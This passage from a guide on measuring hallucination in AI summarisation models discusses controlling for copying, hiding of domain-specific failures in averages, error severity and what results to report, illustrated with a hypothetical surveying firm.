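| DAE, which trains only on words that a metric accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector, which picks the least copied summary that a classifier accepts | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE were more faithful than ordinary BART but no better than the control. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points and faithfulness by 3.8, but the control suggests that this much extra copying would raise faithfulness by only about 0.6 points. It is safer to conclude that a much simpler method could have achieved the same result. With only 200 articles, differences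 of a point or two could also be due to chance.

An evaluator with access to the model's token scores could build a similar control without training anything. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) describes a decoding method that adds a fixed bonus to any token that would continue a two-token sequence from the document, so a larger bonus produces more copying. The evaluator could apply this method to the version of the model from before preference training, try several bonus sizes, and record the coverage and hallucination rate for each. If the preference-trained version hallucinates less than this control at the same coverage, copying does not fully explain its lower hallucination rate.

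BLooP's human evaluation shows why the paired test matters. In 50 pairs of summaries, judges found BLooP's more faithful in 9, less faithful in 4 and equal in 37. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur by chance about 27% of the time. They acknowledge that BLooP's summaries used only half as many of the words that appear in the reference summaries but not in the articles.

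Some developers deliberately train models to copy. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models which copied more hallucinated less on 839 questions about supplied passages. They then used DPO to train models to prefer answers with more copying. Their version of Llama-3-8B, trained on only 365 examples, scored 92.8% on FaithEval's altered passages, compared with 80.2% for Context-DPO.

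However, *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) reports that, on long scientific summaries, training models to prefer heavily copied summaries over reworded ones raised faithfulness scores no more than other ways of choosing the training examples. The evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of copying in each domain.

Whether copying is a problem depends on the reader. A solicitor may prefer the exact words of a contract. But *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes earlier research on answers with citations. In that research, answers that stayed closer to their sources had more accurate citations, but higher citation accuracy was associated with lower perceived usefulness.

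### Averages across domains

An average can hide a domain in which the model got worse. Across Cheang and colleagues' later BBC and CNN articles combined, PEGASUS hallucinated in 79 of 235 summaries (33.6%) and CLIFF in 68 (28.9%). These totals make CLIFF look like a modest improvement everywhere and don't show the rise in hallucinations on CNN articles.

It is hard to predict which domain's high hallucination rate an average will hide. Iyer and Caragea cite a 2024 study by Ramprasad and colleagues, which found that two language models added more unsupported information to summaries of news than to summaries of legal and biomedical documents, although the models had probably seen far more news in training. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested eight ways of making models reason before summarising, along with three models built to reason,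 on eight datasets. They found that how well reasoning worked depended strongly on both the strategy and the kind of summary. Prompting models to reason often brought summaries closer to the references but could make them less faithful, while the models built to reason tended to do the opposite.

### Severity

A hallucination rate gives trivial and dangerous errors the same weight. Adding "US" to "President Joe Biden" counts as much as calling him "Vice President" in a summary of an article about his presidency, though few readers would mind the added "US".

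A wrong construction date is a nuisance to the surveyors, but "no defects in the roof" is dangerous if the surveyor couldn't get into the roof space. Suppose a serious error appeared in 18 of the 120 summaries that had hallucinations before preference training, and in 26 of the 96 that had them afterwards. The overall hallucination rate fell from 30% to 24%, but the share of all summaries with a serious error rose from 4.5% to 6.5%.

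That rise could easily be chance. Detecting a difference between 4.5% and 6.5% with 80% power takes about 2,040 summaries per version if each version summarises different documents. Serious errors are usually too rare to measure in a test of ordinary size, so the firm should list every one it finds and look for a common cause, such as failing to distinguish "not inspected" from "no defect". It can then write or collect more reports that include this distinction and test those separately. It should decide what counts as serious before anyone reads the summaries, or staff may be tempted to excuse errors by the version they hope to buy.

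### What to report

The surveyors could report their result in a few sentences:

On 400 unpublished survey reports, 24% of the model's summaries contained a hallucination (95% interval 20.1–28.4%), compared with 10% on Reddit posts. Preference training lowered the rate on survey reports by 6 points (1.5–10.5), but the summaries also became shorter and included fewer key points. The hallucination rate per claim stayed at about 5%. Serious errors rose from 18 to 26, which may be due to chance.

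A full report should also let readers check the calculation:

- **Documents:** Name the training sets to which the documents are new, how they differ, and how the evaluator chose them and checked for overlap.
- **Models:** Identify both versions, the prompt and the decoding settings.
- **Labels:** Define a hallucination and explain how the evaluator handled disputed cases. For an automatic judge, give its sensitivity and specificity for each version and domain.
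- **Counts:** Give the number of hallucinated summaries and the total for all four rates, with the number of documents that preference training fixed and spoiled in each domain.
- **Uncertainty:** Put an interval on each rate, each fall, the generalisation gap and the retained reduction. Disclose how many comparisons the evaluator made.
- **Refusals:** Give the answer rate and the results on documents that both versions summarised.
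- **Length and content:** Give the claims per summary, the rate per claim and the share of key points included.
- **Copying:** Give the coverage for both versions and compare them at equal coverage.
- **Domains and severity:** Report each domain and the serious errors separately, alongside any average.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The rate falls in both domains, with no loss of key points and no rise in refusals or copying | Preference training made summaries more faithful on both kinds of document |
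| The rate falls on source documents, and the interval for target documents is narrow and close to zero | Little or none of the benefit carried over |
| The rate falls on source documents, and the interval for target documents is wide and includes zero | The test was too small to show whether the benefit carried over |
| The gap is large, but the rate fell by a similar amount in both domains | The benefit carried over, and the target documents were harder from the start |
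| The gap is small, but the rate on source documents barely changed | There was little benefit to carry over, so the retained reduction means nothing |
| The rate per summary falls, but the rate per claim doesn't | The model hallucinates less often because it writes less |
| The fall disappears on documents that both versions summarised | The model refuses the documents it would have got wrong |
| The fall disappears at equal coverage | The model copies more, which may or may not suit the reader |
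| The average falls, but one domain gets worse | The model needs more testing before anyone uses it in that domain |
| The total falls, but serious errors don't | The summaries contain fewer errors but may be no safer to rely on |
| No hallucinations in *n* summaries | The true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n* |
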